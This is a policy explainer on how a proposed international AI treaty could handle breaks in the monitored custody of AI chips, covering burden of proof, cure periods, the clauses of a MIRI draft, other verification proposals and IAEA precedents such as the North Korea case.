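# Treaty rules on burden of proof and cure periods after a break in custody of AI chips

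## What is a custody break, and what must a treaty decide about it?

A custody break is a period in which seals, cameras, records or inspectors fail to show where monitored AI chips were and whether anyone touched them. The idea belongs to a kind of treaty that only researchers have drafted so far. Governments would cap the development of advanced AI, and each would reassure the others by keeping its most powerful chips in declared places open to inspection. The host is the state that has the chips on its territory or under its control, and the inspectorate is the body that checks them. Theft or a secret programme can cause a break, but so can a power cut or a forklift accident, and the inspectorate often cannot tell which it was on the day the break is discovered.

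The closest working model is nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record that nobody has moved or altered an item since inspectors verified it. A chip treaty could borrow the term but would have to define it, because the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* has no legal status and is not a basis for settling disputes over the wording of an agreement (IAEA 2022, foreword).

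### Why the chips matter

Companies train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips, which are harder to copy than software or ideas. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Both wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants a halt to the race toward superintelligence. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because a hidden site may be hard to spot and developers may soon be able to spread one training run over many small sites.

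One argument for tracking AI chips works by elimination. If inspectors can account for nearly every chip and show that each is being used for something harmless, too few are left for a secret project. Each chip that inspectors can no longer account for weakens the argument.

A later MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. In Scher and colleagues' view, the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's stock. A few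 hundred missing chips are therefore serious even if the world holds millions. They may also become more serious over time, because Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability has historically fallen about threefold a year.

### What monitoring establishes, and what a lapse takes away

Each custody tool has a different purpose. A register lists who owns which chips and where they are. Inspectors test the register by visiting sites, counting chips, and checking a random sample against the entries. Their findings are reliable for the day of the visit. After that, cameras watch the chips and the exits, and seals show visible damage if someone opens a container. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report estimates that states could start physical inspections of this sort almost immediately, with existing technology.

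Scher and Thiergart note that tamper-evident measures such as seals help detect a violator but do not by themselves prevent tampering, so they need enforcement behind them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes registering chips at manufacture and auditing the sites that hold them, similarly warns that a whole custody system risks becoming symbolic without routine and credible verification.

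When the tools lapse, the inspectorate loses its grounds for believing that the chips stayed put, but it has no new reason to believe that they moved. Most of the legal difficulty comes from not knowing whether the host diverted chips. Searching for them may not help much. Scher and Thiergart expect lost or stolen chips to be hard to find because they look like any other computer hardware from a distance and have no notable physical signature.

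Breaks would also be fairly common, judging by the scale of nuclear inspection. The IAEA Bulletin reports that inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, with a core group of about 275 inspectors regularly in the field and more than 1,300 facilities and other locations to cover. With that many seals, some will fail for innocent reasons. Treating every failure as cheating would therefore lead to regular false accusations, while ignoring every failure would give states an obvious way to cheat.

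### Nine dark days

In a hypothetical case, a host stores 2,000 H100-equivalent chips, worth roughly $60 million at 2025 prices, in sealed containers under the inspectorate's cameras. The camera feed cuts out for nine days. When it returns, inspectors find broken seals on two containers, which hold 200 chips according to the register. The other seals are intact.

A contractor may have knocked out the power and then moved the two containers to reach the fuse box. Someone may have taken the chips and left scrap of the same weight. Someone may also have borrowed the chips and returned them, or opened them to defeat their security features and then put them back.

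The obvious response is re-verification, which means counting and checking the chips again to establish a new trusted record. This can show that chips are missing, for example if inspectors open the containers and find only 140 of the 200. But even if all 200 are there, inspectors still do not know where the chips were last week.

A rough calculation shows how much that missing week could matter. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 200 chips working for the full nine days would complete about 6 × 10²² operations. That is six times the MIRI draft's threshold for requiring approval and about a sixteenth of its threshold for banning training outright. This is an upper limit, since a thief would lose days to transport and installation. If the chips were never returned, they would pass the ban threshold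 in a little under five months.

So finding all the chips present on the tenth day would rule out the worst outcome but would not clear the host. If any were missing, there would be limited time to act.

### Five decisions

Whoever drafts the treaty has to settle five matters before such a case arises, because afterwards each side will know which answer suits it.

1. Notice. How soon must the host report the break, and does the clock start when the cameras fail, when a guard notices, or when someone finds the broken seals? The drafters must also choose whether to impose a standstill, a duty to leave the affected chips unmoved and unused until inspectors have checked them.

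2. Inspection. Who can send inspectors, how fast, and to see what? The inspectorate might act on its own authority, as the IAEA does when it seeks a special inspection, a visit beyond the routine ones for cases where the available information is not enough. Another party might demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site in the host's territory. In the example, inspectors might have a right to open two containers or all of them.

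3. Burden of proof. If the inspection leaves the facts unclear, does the host have to show that the 200 chips stayed in the store, or does the inspectorate have to show that they left?

4. Effect of refusal. The host may turn inspectors away, or admit them to the building and keep the two containers shut, citing commercial secrets. The treaty could make that refusal a violation in its own right, or treat it as evidence of diversion, or attach nothing to it.

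5. Cure period and consequences. How long does the host have to put things right, what counts as putting them right, and what happens on the day after the deadline?

The answer to the last of these questions depends on which formal finding the inspectorate can make. An inability-to-verify finding means the inspectorate cannot confirm that nobody diverted anything, while a non-compliance finding means the state has broken its obligations. The nine dark days by themselves support only an inability-to-verify finding. If a treaty attaches consequences only to non-compliance, the inspectorate could make that finding accurately but could not act on it.

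### Who loses when the facts stay unclear

Four legal terms do most of the work in these decisions, and all four have counterparts in ordinary life.

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the facts stay unclear. For example, a customer may say that a parcel never came while the shop says it did, and neither has evidence. If the burden is on the shop, the customer gets a refund.

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before a decision-maker treats a fact as established. For example, a criminal court may acquit a man of punching someone in a bar because reasonable doubt remains, while a civil court orders him to pay for the injury because he more likely than not threw the punch.

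A rebuttable presumption means that once one side proves a certain fact, a second fact is treated as true unless the other side disproves it. For example, when one car runs into the back of another, many legal systems presume that the driver behind was at fault. That driver can avoid blame by showing that the car in front reversed.

A cure period is a fixed time in which a party can correct a failure before consequences follow. For example, a tenant who misses the rent may get a letter allowing 14 days to pay before the landlord can move to end the lease.

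In the chip store, the treaty could presume that the 200 chips had been diverted once the inspectorate showed that the seals were broken and the cameras were dark. The host would then have to rebut that presumption with door logs, guard rosters, power records or the chips themselves. The standard of proof determines how convincing the rebuttal must be, and the cure period determines how long the host has to assemble it.

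A treaty with no rule on burden of proof works much like one that awards every unclear case to the host. Drafters may be tempted to leave the rule out anyway, since clauses about blame are the hardest to negotiate. By default, international tribunals, like most domestic courts, require whoever asserts a fact to prove it. Here the inspectorate or a rival state would have to prove that the host diverted 200 chips, and the best evidence would have been nine days of video that does not exist. The host holds any other surviving records, and without a clause requiring it to hand them over, it may have no duty to do so. The accusation would therefore fail, which gives a state that wants 200 chips good reason to arrange a camera failure.

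The wording of the basic obligation can shift the burden of proof even if the treaty never mentions proof. If the host has promised only not to divert chips, its accuser must prove diversion, but if it has promised to keep them under continuous monitoring, a camera outage alone may put it in breach. A treaty that doesn't assign the burden of proof also doesn't reliably protect an honest host. A rival that cannot win the legal argument may still act on its suspicions by leaving the treaty or secretly moving its own chips, and the host will have no agreed procedure for clearing its name.

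The scheme proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the latest holder in the chain of custody responsible for a diverted chip, which gives each company a reason to watch its stock. But the scheme presupposes that the chip was diverted, and after a custody break that is the point in dispute.

### The diplomatic position in late 2026

No treaty of this kind is in force. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for their draft did not exist. The draft centers on the United States and China, so talks between those two governments are the best measure of how far it is from adoption.

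By early December 2026, the talks had produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a hotline for communicating about incidents. The White House announced both after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, and China's state news agency reported them in *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026). According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it remained unclear which incidents would warrant using the hotline and what notice each side would give the other. The two governments had left these early versions of the notice problem open.

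Before Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. None of these steps involves counting, sealing or inspecting chips. Washington still controls China's access to chips on its own, through export licences. The most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence is Nvidia's H200, according to AsiaOne's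 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

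## What do draft AI agreements say about lost custody?

Scher and colleagues released the fullest published draft in November 2025. Its fifteen articles cover in some detail how a government should declare, move and retire its chips, but they contain much less on what happens if inspectors lose track of them. Scher and colleagues present the text as an illustration, call its numbers best guesses and leave many details to annexes that negotiators would write later, so some of the gaps may be deliberate. Still, a government that signed the current text would have to handle a custody break under its existing clauses.

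Two bodies would run the agreement. The Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, would carry out inspections. The Executive Council would oversee the Technical Body, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. The Council would decide by consensus, and either member could veto a Technical Body decision.

### Tracking chips from declaration to destruction

Article V's custody rules require each state to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities within 120 days of the agreement's start. Each state must also give the Technical Body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. To move chips, a host must give 14 days' notice and wait for the Technical Body's approval, and inspectors may watch the move. In an emergency, the host may move chips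 for safety or security reasons first and then notify the Technical Body and the Council "as soon as practicable". The Technical Body then checks that the transfer took place as reported.

Article VII covers what the chips do. States accept continuous on-site verification at declared sites, which may involve resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. It may also involve on-chip devices that let the Council switch the chips off remotely if it cannot verify compliance. At sites sensitive for national security, the Technical Body may rely more on automated monitoring and send fewer foreign inspectors.

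The 90-day register would be slow to reveal a loss. A host that lost 1,000 H100s the day after filing an update could wait almost three months to correct the entry. By Scher and colleagues' figures, those chips could complete a banned training run in about 12 days. The draft therefore depends on cameras and inspectors to notice a loss, but a custody break is by definition a period when they may miss one.

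### Clauses that already count against the host

The draft has no general rule on burden of proof, but four of its clauses cover missing information, and in all four it counts against whoever holds the chips, makes them or trains models on them.

| Clause | What is missing | What follows | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II(2)(a) | The purpose of unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits | The agreement assumes that the purpose is superintelligence | No procedure for disproving it |
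| Article V(7) | Proof that a broken or surplus chip is beyond use | The chip counts as working | The Technical Body certifies its destruction |
| Article VI(2) | Working surveillance of a chip factory | The factory stops making AI chips | The Technical Body declares the surveillance acceptable |
| Article VII(3) | Enough assurance that chips are not doing prohibited work | The host powers them off, and inspectors or approved devices keep checking that they stay off | No end point set |

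The rule on broken chips is the clearest rebuttable presumption of the four. To remove 30 broken chips from its inventory, a host must destroy them under supervision, by an approved method, and obtain a certificate. Reporting that it threw them away is not enough. This is reasonable because the host controls the evidence and can produce it easily. The same reasoning would support a rule that chips count as available for prohibited use whenever nobody can show where they were. The draft by Scher and colleagues does not include that rule, and its Article V(7) applies only to chips that have left service.

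Article VII(3) comes closer to a rule for custody breaks. The Technical Body does not have to show that anyone misused the chips, or that the host caused the monitoring to fail. It only has to conclude that its methods no longer give sufficient assurance, and the host's chips are then switched off, so doubt counts against the host. But the draft does not define "sufficient assurance" or set a deadline for switching off. The clause also concerns what chips are doing, not where they are, which is the first question after a custody break.

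### The nine dark days under the draft

In the storage example, 2,000 H100s were in sealed containers. The cameras were down for nine days, and inspectors then found broken seals on two containers that should hold 200 chips.

Suppose one of the host's guards noticed the broken seals on the third day. By then the inspectorate knew its video feed was down, but only the host knew about the seals, and no clause requires the host to tell anyone. Article IV of Scher and colleagues' draft does include such a duty for training runs. A state that discovers a run above the limits must report and halt it, and the run can resume only with the Technical Body's approval. Drafters could apply the same reporting and halt requirements to chips with few changes.

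The emergency-transfer rule might fill part of the gap if a contractor had moved the containers to reach the fuse box. But the draft does not define "transfer", and moving containers a few metres across a warehouse floor may not count as one. Even if the rule applied, "as soon as practicable" has no outer limit, so a dishonest host could delay. The host would also be the first to describe the emergency.

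On the tenth day the Technical Body could invoke Article VII(3) and require the host to power off the chips, but they are already off and in boxes. The order might still be useful, because someone would have to keep checking that the chips stayed off, and that could bring inspectors into the store. It would not show what happened during the previous nine days, and the host could not power off chips that had left the building.

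Inspectors would next want to open the two containers. Article V makes declared facilities accessible to physical inspection and provides for "timely access" to facilities and records, but it does not specify a number of hours or whether access to a store includes access to a closed container. If the host let the inspectors into the building but kept the containers shut, citing commercial secrets, no clause would expressly make this a violation. By contrast, Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues expressly makes the mistreatment of whistleblowers a violation. A lawyer could argue that the host had broken its promise to accept continuous verification. The argument is good, but the Technical Body would have to win it before the refusal had any consequences.

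A rival government could complain under Article XI. The host would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within 5 days, which is half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The draft does not specify what a clarification must contain, so the host could meet the deadline with a letter blaming the contractor. A host that lost or withheld its door logs would be in no worse position than one that sent everything.

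The rival could also request a challenge inspection, either after this exchange or straight away. Article X requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities". Dangerous activities include precursor steps covered by Articles IV to IX, so keeping chips at an undeclared site might qualify, but the parties could dispute whether two broken seals are credible information that someone has done so. If the Council approved the request, the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. Until then, officials from another state could search people and vehicles leaving the site. The searches would protect any chips still inside, but anyone who wanted to remove chips would already have had nine days to do so.

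The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one state's territory, unless the Council agrees to change the number. That may be enough for suspected secret data centres, but it looks low if custody breaks have to use the same procedure. In a country with hundreds of declared sites, custody breaks caused by power cuts could use up all 20 inspections.

Suppose inspectors open the containers and find only 140 of the 200 chips. Article V requires each state to ensure that every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within its jurisdiction is in a declared facility. If the missing 60 chips are together somewhere in the country, the host is therefore in breach, whoever took them. If someone has split them into four lots of 15, no lot exceeds the threshold. The draft forbids states from splitting clusters to avoid the rule, but it does not specify who must prove whether the state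 or a thief split these chips.

If inspectors find all 200 chips, the draft provides for almost nothing more. The host promised to accept monitoring but not that it would work, so the power cut is not obviously a breach. The Technical Body has no power to issue an inability-to-verify finding, though the Council can ask it for more documents, closed technical sessions and recommendations. The Council must determine that a violation took place before it can impose anything under Article XI. It can then require extra monitoring, require the host to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action by member states.

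The Council can require extra monitoring under Article XI only after the host has been declared a violator, even though an honest host might welcome more cameras after a power cut to help restore trust. The draft also sets no cure period, so the host has no fixed time in which to rebuild the record. Nor does it define a rebuilt record, so the host cannot tell when the matter is closed.

Some of this would be easy to fix. The Director-General can propose changes to the protocols for applying Articles V and VII. These could include a reporting deadline or a rule on opening containers, but Council members can veto them. When waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can change some rules alone for 30 days. This power covers computing thresholds, the size of covered clusters and the boundaries of restricted research, but not inspections.

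### Two members, two vetoes

All of this depends on the Council being willing to act. A challenge inspection needs consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Each could also block a finding that it had violated the agreement. A conclusion under Article VII(3) seems most naturally read as a decision of the Technical Body, in which case each could also veto an order to switch off its own chips. Even when an inspection goes ahead, the inspected state must approve the team's members. States outside the Council have only this last protection, so the presumptions bind them more tightly than they bind the two countries at the centre of frontier AI development.

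Scher and colleagues accept this imbalance because no agreement would work without both powers and because a small Council can change the rules quickly. As a substitute for inspection, the United States and China would each run their own verification effort using their intelligence services, and the Technical Body would have to give them everything it learned, unfiltered. If seals broke in a Texas warehouse, China would be entitled to the inspection records even if the United States vetoed a challenge inspection.

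Beijing could cite those records to justify "Protective Actions" under Article XII, which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Any member state may take these actions if it has credible evidence that another is pursuing superintelligence, or is about to, in breach of certain articles. Scher and colleagues make force a last resort, and outside emergencies a state should first try steps such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, but it does not need the Council's permission. The Council reviews the action afterwards, and if the state that acted is a Council member, it can block a finding against itself.

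The draft lists breaches of Articles V and VII as helping to justify a Protective Action, but not breaches of Article X, which covers inspections. Refusing inspectors therefore does not by itself justify an attack. This restraint is sensible, but it leaves a large gap between a refused inspection and the use of force, and the draft provides no verdict to fill it when the host is a Council member. Scher and colleagues hope that deadlines of hours and days are short enough for governments to wait for a ruling before they act, but a veto would prevent any ruling.

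A closely related text removes the veto. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online alongside the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a 15-member Council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A majority can approve a challenge inspection. This would solve the problem in principle, but the United States and China seem unlikely to let a majority of other governments send inspectors into their data centres.

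The two texts also differ on what happens when officials don't reply. In the 15-member version, a state that reports a planned training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations can treat 30 days without a reply as approval, unless the agency gives notice that it needs longer. In the version by Scher and colleagues, nobody may start such a run without written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Drafters of a custody rule face the same choice, because they must decide whether the chips stay frozen if an inspectorate is slow to accept or reject a host's explanation.

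### Other proposals on failed checks

Other researchers have focused more on checking compliance than on what happens after a failed check, but several of their ideas are relevant to the missing rules.

Harack, Trager and colleagues describe an "asymmetric burden of proof" in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The phrase refers to a practical difficulty, not a legal rule. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it can hardly prove that it lacks one. A host faces the same difficulty after a break in custody. In a routine inspection, it can show that 2,000 chips are in the store by opening the boxes. After a break, it has to show that nobody used 200 of them last week, and no single piece of evidence can establish that.

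This matters for any rule that puts the burden of proof on the host, since an innocent host may be unable to meet it. The Oxford report offers a partial solution, the same argument by elimination that supports tracking chips. In the storage example, a host that cannot prove its chips were idle may still be able to prove that 180 of the 200 never left, perhaps because a second camera covered one container and part of the other. A treaty could give credit for this partial proof and limit the consequences to the remaining 20.

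Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make the most direct suggestions about refusal in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper. They note that a state which is breaking the rules may refuse to cooperate, and that a treaty could respond in two ways. It could presume that a refusal indicates a real violation, as they say happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or it could make the refusal a procedural violation in its own right. Under the presumption, a host that kept two containers shut would be treated as having diverted 200 chips. Under the procedural rule, it would have broken its duty to open them, but whether it had diverted the chips would remain undecided.

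A historical case in the Oxford report counts against the presumption. Harack and colleagues write that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors in Iraq because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers. Governments with secrets have reasons unrelated to the treaty for refusing inspection, and AI chips will sometimes sit in military or intelligence facilities. Treating a refusal as a procedural violation is safer, because the host is then penalised only for what it demonstrably did. This deters cheating only if the penalty is heavy enough that a guilty host would not prefer it to being caught with missing chips.

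Baker and colleagues would also reduce the number of breaks that leave inspectors with nothing. They describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance:

- security features built into chips
- devices that intercept traffic between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

If a camera fails, inspectors could still interview the guards and the contractor. But Baker and colleagues designed the scheme to oversee thousands of chips running for months. A nine-day run of 200 chips, as in the storage example, would fall well below that scale.

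The most practical follow-up procedure comes from work on American export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that could be working within about a year, including random return requests. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, would pick chips from a registry by serial number and require the owner to ship them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. A missing chip, a late arrival or signs of tampering would trigger further investigation or an on-site inspection.

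The request puts the burden on the party that has the chip, and an honest owner can easily comply. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 data-centre chips in which operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults, or roughly nine in every 2,000, so pulling a few more for inspection would add little work. In the storage example, inspectors could ask for ten chips from the two suspect containers. If 60 of the 200 chips in those containers were missing, there would be about a 97 per cent chance that the owner could not produce at least one of the ten. If inspectors drew the ten from all 2,000 chips in the store, the chance would fall to about 26 per cent, so the treaty should let them choose where to sample.

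A failed request leads to an inspection, not directly to a finding of violation. The draft by Scher and colleagues lacks this intermediate step. Avellar and Grunewald argue that investigators should always follow up when there is reason for suspicion, and that a confirmed violation should always lead to enforcement. Their inspection reports would also record any discrepancies, along with explanations or proposed corrections. This is the beginning of a cure procedure, but it has no deadline.

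A host that had removed its chips and already returned them would pass this check, and one that could retrieve them within 48 hours might pass too. Fakes could also defeat the method. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men connected to the server maker Super Micro had smuggled servers to China and shown inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers. Counting boxes after a custody break would not have exposed the replicas. A popular alternative estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a signal, but this works only when the chip is installed and connected, not when it is in storage or in transit.

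A treaty inspectorate would also have less power than Washington, which can make return requests a condition of selling the chips. The inspectorate would not be selling chips, so it would have only the rights that the host had agreed to in advance.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, raises the question of how much uncertainty to tolerate. The plan would track 98.5 per cent of chips through audited sites, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes it as, at its most basic, an arms control deal between the United States and China. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* had already named chip tracking, on-chip mechanisms and an international chip registry as possible tools.

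That figure would leave 1.5 per cent of chips untracked. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 1.5 per cent is about 300,000. By comparison, 200 chips in a warehouse is a small number, and a treaty could reasonably excuse small breaks from the full procedure. Scher and colleagues would disagree, because they think the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Any exemption would also need a running total for each host, since a state could otherwise take 200 chips repeatedly, knowing that the inspectorate would overlook each loss.

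Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and found challenge inspections in six of them. Their own analysis relies on Article VII(3) of the draft by Scher and colleagues. They reason that if monitoring leaves doubt, the operator can cut the power, and that this will work because every chip is in a controlled facility. After a custody break, whether every chip is still there is the fact in dispute. Their findings on detection also suggest that inspectors could not count on finding chips that had left, because about 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside.

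Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, leaving out legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions. They leave to later research what should trigger a response to a violation and how governments should resolve disputes.

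## What does the IAEA do when it cannot verify?

The draft AI agreements give an inspectorate no formal way to declare that it can no longer vouch for a host's chips. The IAEA has had one for nuclear material since 1971. Its inspectors, analysts and lawyers work for a Director General, who reports to a Board of Governors. The Board has 35 member states and generally meets five times a year, according to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*. It oversees comprehensive safeguards agreements, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires of its members without nuclear weapons. Each agreement follows a model text called INFCIRC/153 and covers all of a state's nuclear material. The state keeps accounts of that material, and the IAEA checks them.

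### Two findings and a demand

When inspectors cannot clear a state, the Board can make either of two findings, with the option of making a demand first. The demand and one finding come from the model agreement, and the other finding comes from the Statute, the IAEA's founding treaty.

| Decision | What the Board has to conclude | What follows | Protection for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand (paragraph 18) | Some action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verification | The state must act without delay | None specific to the demand |
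| Inability to verify (paragraph 19) | The IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" to weapons | The Board may report the state to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly | The Board must weigh the assurance that existing safeguards provide and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it |
| Non-compliance (Article XII.C of the Statute) | The state has failed to comply with its safeguards agreement | The Board must call for an immediate remedy and must report the state to the same bodies | Penalties follow only if the state fails to correct the breach "within a reasonable time" |

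The IAEA's penalties are modest. Its Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of equipment, and the IAEA can suspend a state's membership rights. The agency cannot physically stop a diversion, so its main tool is the report to the Security Council, as UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) explains. Olli Heinonen, who wrote the paper, once ran the IAEA's safeguards department.

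The Statute does not define a reasonable time for correction or set a deadline for the Board's own report. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but reported it to the Security Council only in September 2026, by 23 votes to three, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

There is no agreed definition of non-compliance. According to Alvira's *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (2026), the term does not appear in the NPT or the safeguards agreements, and the Board has never tried to define it, presumably to leave room for unusual cases. John Carlson, a safeguards specialist at a Vienna think tank, argues in *IAEA safeguards* (2022) that the term should cover only violations that concern the agreement's purpose. The law professor Daniel Joyner uses it more broadly. In a debate published by Ford in *IAEA Legal Standards*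 (2012), he argued that non-compliance can include minor accounting mistakes, so a finding of non-compliance does not by itself show a breach of the NPT.

The Board must report any non-compliance it finds, but this vagueness lets it decline to make a finding. UNIDIR lists eight cases that Directors General had brought to the Board by 2020. The Board reported six of them to the Security Council, including two, Romania and Libya, for information only, because those states had already corrected the problem. It never reported South Korea or Egypt, although both had failed to declare nuclear work.

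The demand under paragraph 18 prevents a state from using arbitration to delay access. If inspectors want a special inspection of a site outside their routine list, the model agreement requires them to consult the state and get its agreement, and the state can take a disagreement to arbitration. Each side then has 30 days to name an arbitrator, and those two arbitrators have another 30 to choose a third, before anyone hears the case. But once the Board has declared access essential and urgent, the state has to grant it even if arbitration is under way. A finding under paragraph 19 cannot go to arbitration.

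### Must the Board show diversion?

The wording of paragraph 19 does not require the Board to show that a state diverted anything. It is harder to say how much doubt is enough. Taken literally, the clause would apply to every state, because no inspectorate can prove that something never happened. Laura Rockwood, an IAEA lawyer for 28 years, recalls in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that Hans Blix, then Director General, conceded in 1995 that no safeguards system could give absolute assurance. There must therefore be something more than bare doubt before a state has a case to answer.

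Carlson looks to the negotiations of 1970–71, when a committee of governments wrote the model agreement. The negotiators thought that the IAEA was unlikely ever to prove diversion, since inspectors would probably find signs of weapons work rather than a weapon. They therefore made detecting diversion "for purposes unknown" an aim of safeguards, so inspectors do not have to show what the missing material was for. According to a later review of the talks, they wrote paragraph 19 so that the Board could act "even when it cannot reach a definitive finding of non-compliance". To protect states from trivial complaints, they also required the Board to give the state a chance to reassure it before acting. If the state wastes that chance, the Board has a further reason to act.

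Carlson thinks the Board can conclude that a state diverted material only if the evidence makes diversion more likely than not, which he describes as the usual standard in international fact-finding. The Board cannot infer diversion just because it does not know what happened to some material. If the state offers a reasonable explanation, the IAEA has to investigate it seriously.

He is stricter with a state that has failed to declare material. He presumes that the omission may be part of a plan to divert, and the state has to satisfy the IAEA that it was not. When a state refuses to cooperate, he thinks the Board can find non-compliance without deciding whether anyone diverted anything.

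The standard therefore depends on what the Board wants to declare. To declare a diversion, it needs evidence that diversion is probable, but it can declare that the IAEA cannot verify if it has looked properly, heard the state and still cannot rule diversion out. Carlson blurs this distinction somewhat by treating paragraph 19 as a route to a non-compliance finding. The sentence he quotes from the review suggests that the Board can also act without such a finding.

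Carlson and Heinonen also disagree about the word "may". Carlson thinks it confirms that the Board has the power to report a doubtful case, but does not let the Board keep quiet about non-compliance it has found. Heinonen thinks it leaves the decision to report with the Board. A chip treaty could avoid this argument by stating separately when its council can report and when it has to.

The negotiating history is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Carlson relies on a review that American participants in the talks prepared for their government. They completed it in 1984, and the government kept it confidential until 1996, according to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997). Negotiators from other countries checked the review, but the IAEA's official records of the talks are not public.

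In 1995 the IAEA's staff asked the Board to confirm that safeguards agreements were meant to detect undeclared nuclear activities as well as the diversion of declared material. Brazil's representative, who had studied the committee's records, objected that they did not support the staff's account of what the drafters had wanted. Pierre-Emmanuel Dupont quotes her at length in *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (Arms Control Law, 2013). Other countries, including Cuba, Mexico, India, China and Russia, also had reservations. The Brazilian objection concerned undeclared material, not the standard of proof, but it is a reason to be cautious about any claim that the drafters' intentions are settled.

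Joyner builds on the same objection to read the Board's powers much more narrowly. In Arms Control Law's *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards, Exceeding its Legal Mandate* (2012), he argues that the IAEA may lawfully examine only whether a state has diverted the nuclear material it declared. On this view, the agency exceeds its authority when it reports that it cannot rule out undeclared material. His best argument comes from the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that the Board approved in 1997 and that gives inspectors access to more places and information. He asks why governments needed the Protocol if the IAEA could already look for undeclared material.

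Rockwood answers that the IAEA already had the authority and that the Protocol supplied better tools. She adds that the drafters of the model agreement considered and rejected a proposal to limit inspections to what a state had reported. Ford objects that, in practice, Joyner's test would let a state escape inspection by leaving a plant off its declaration. The text of paragraph 19 also counts against Joyner, because it refers to material "required to be safeguarded", which includes material that a state should have declared but did not.

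### North Korea, 1992–93

The Board made both findings about North Korea on the same day in April 1993. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) reproduces the resolutions and much of the correspondence, so readers can follow the procedure almost day by day.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. That May it declared its nuclear material, including some plutonium. It told inspectors it had separated this plutonium in a single operation in 1990, using fuel from a small reactor at its Yongbyon research centre.

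Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the liquid waste from the process. Both carry traces of the fuel they came from, so if North Korea's account was true, the plutonium, the waste and the reactor's declared history should have matched. By July it was clear that they did not. The IAEA could not rule out that North Korea had processed more fuel than it had declared and was holding extra plutonium, which might amount to grams or kilograms. The IAEA considers about 8 kilograms enough that a bomb cannot be ruled out.

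The IAEA was trying to create a trusted starting record for North Korea, which it had never had. Nothing had gone wrong with a seal or camera, so the case is closer to a disputed first register of chips than to a break in custody. But the Board faced the same question of what to do when the facts stay unclear.

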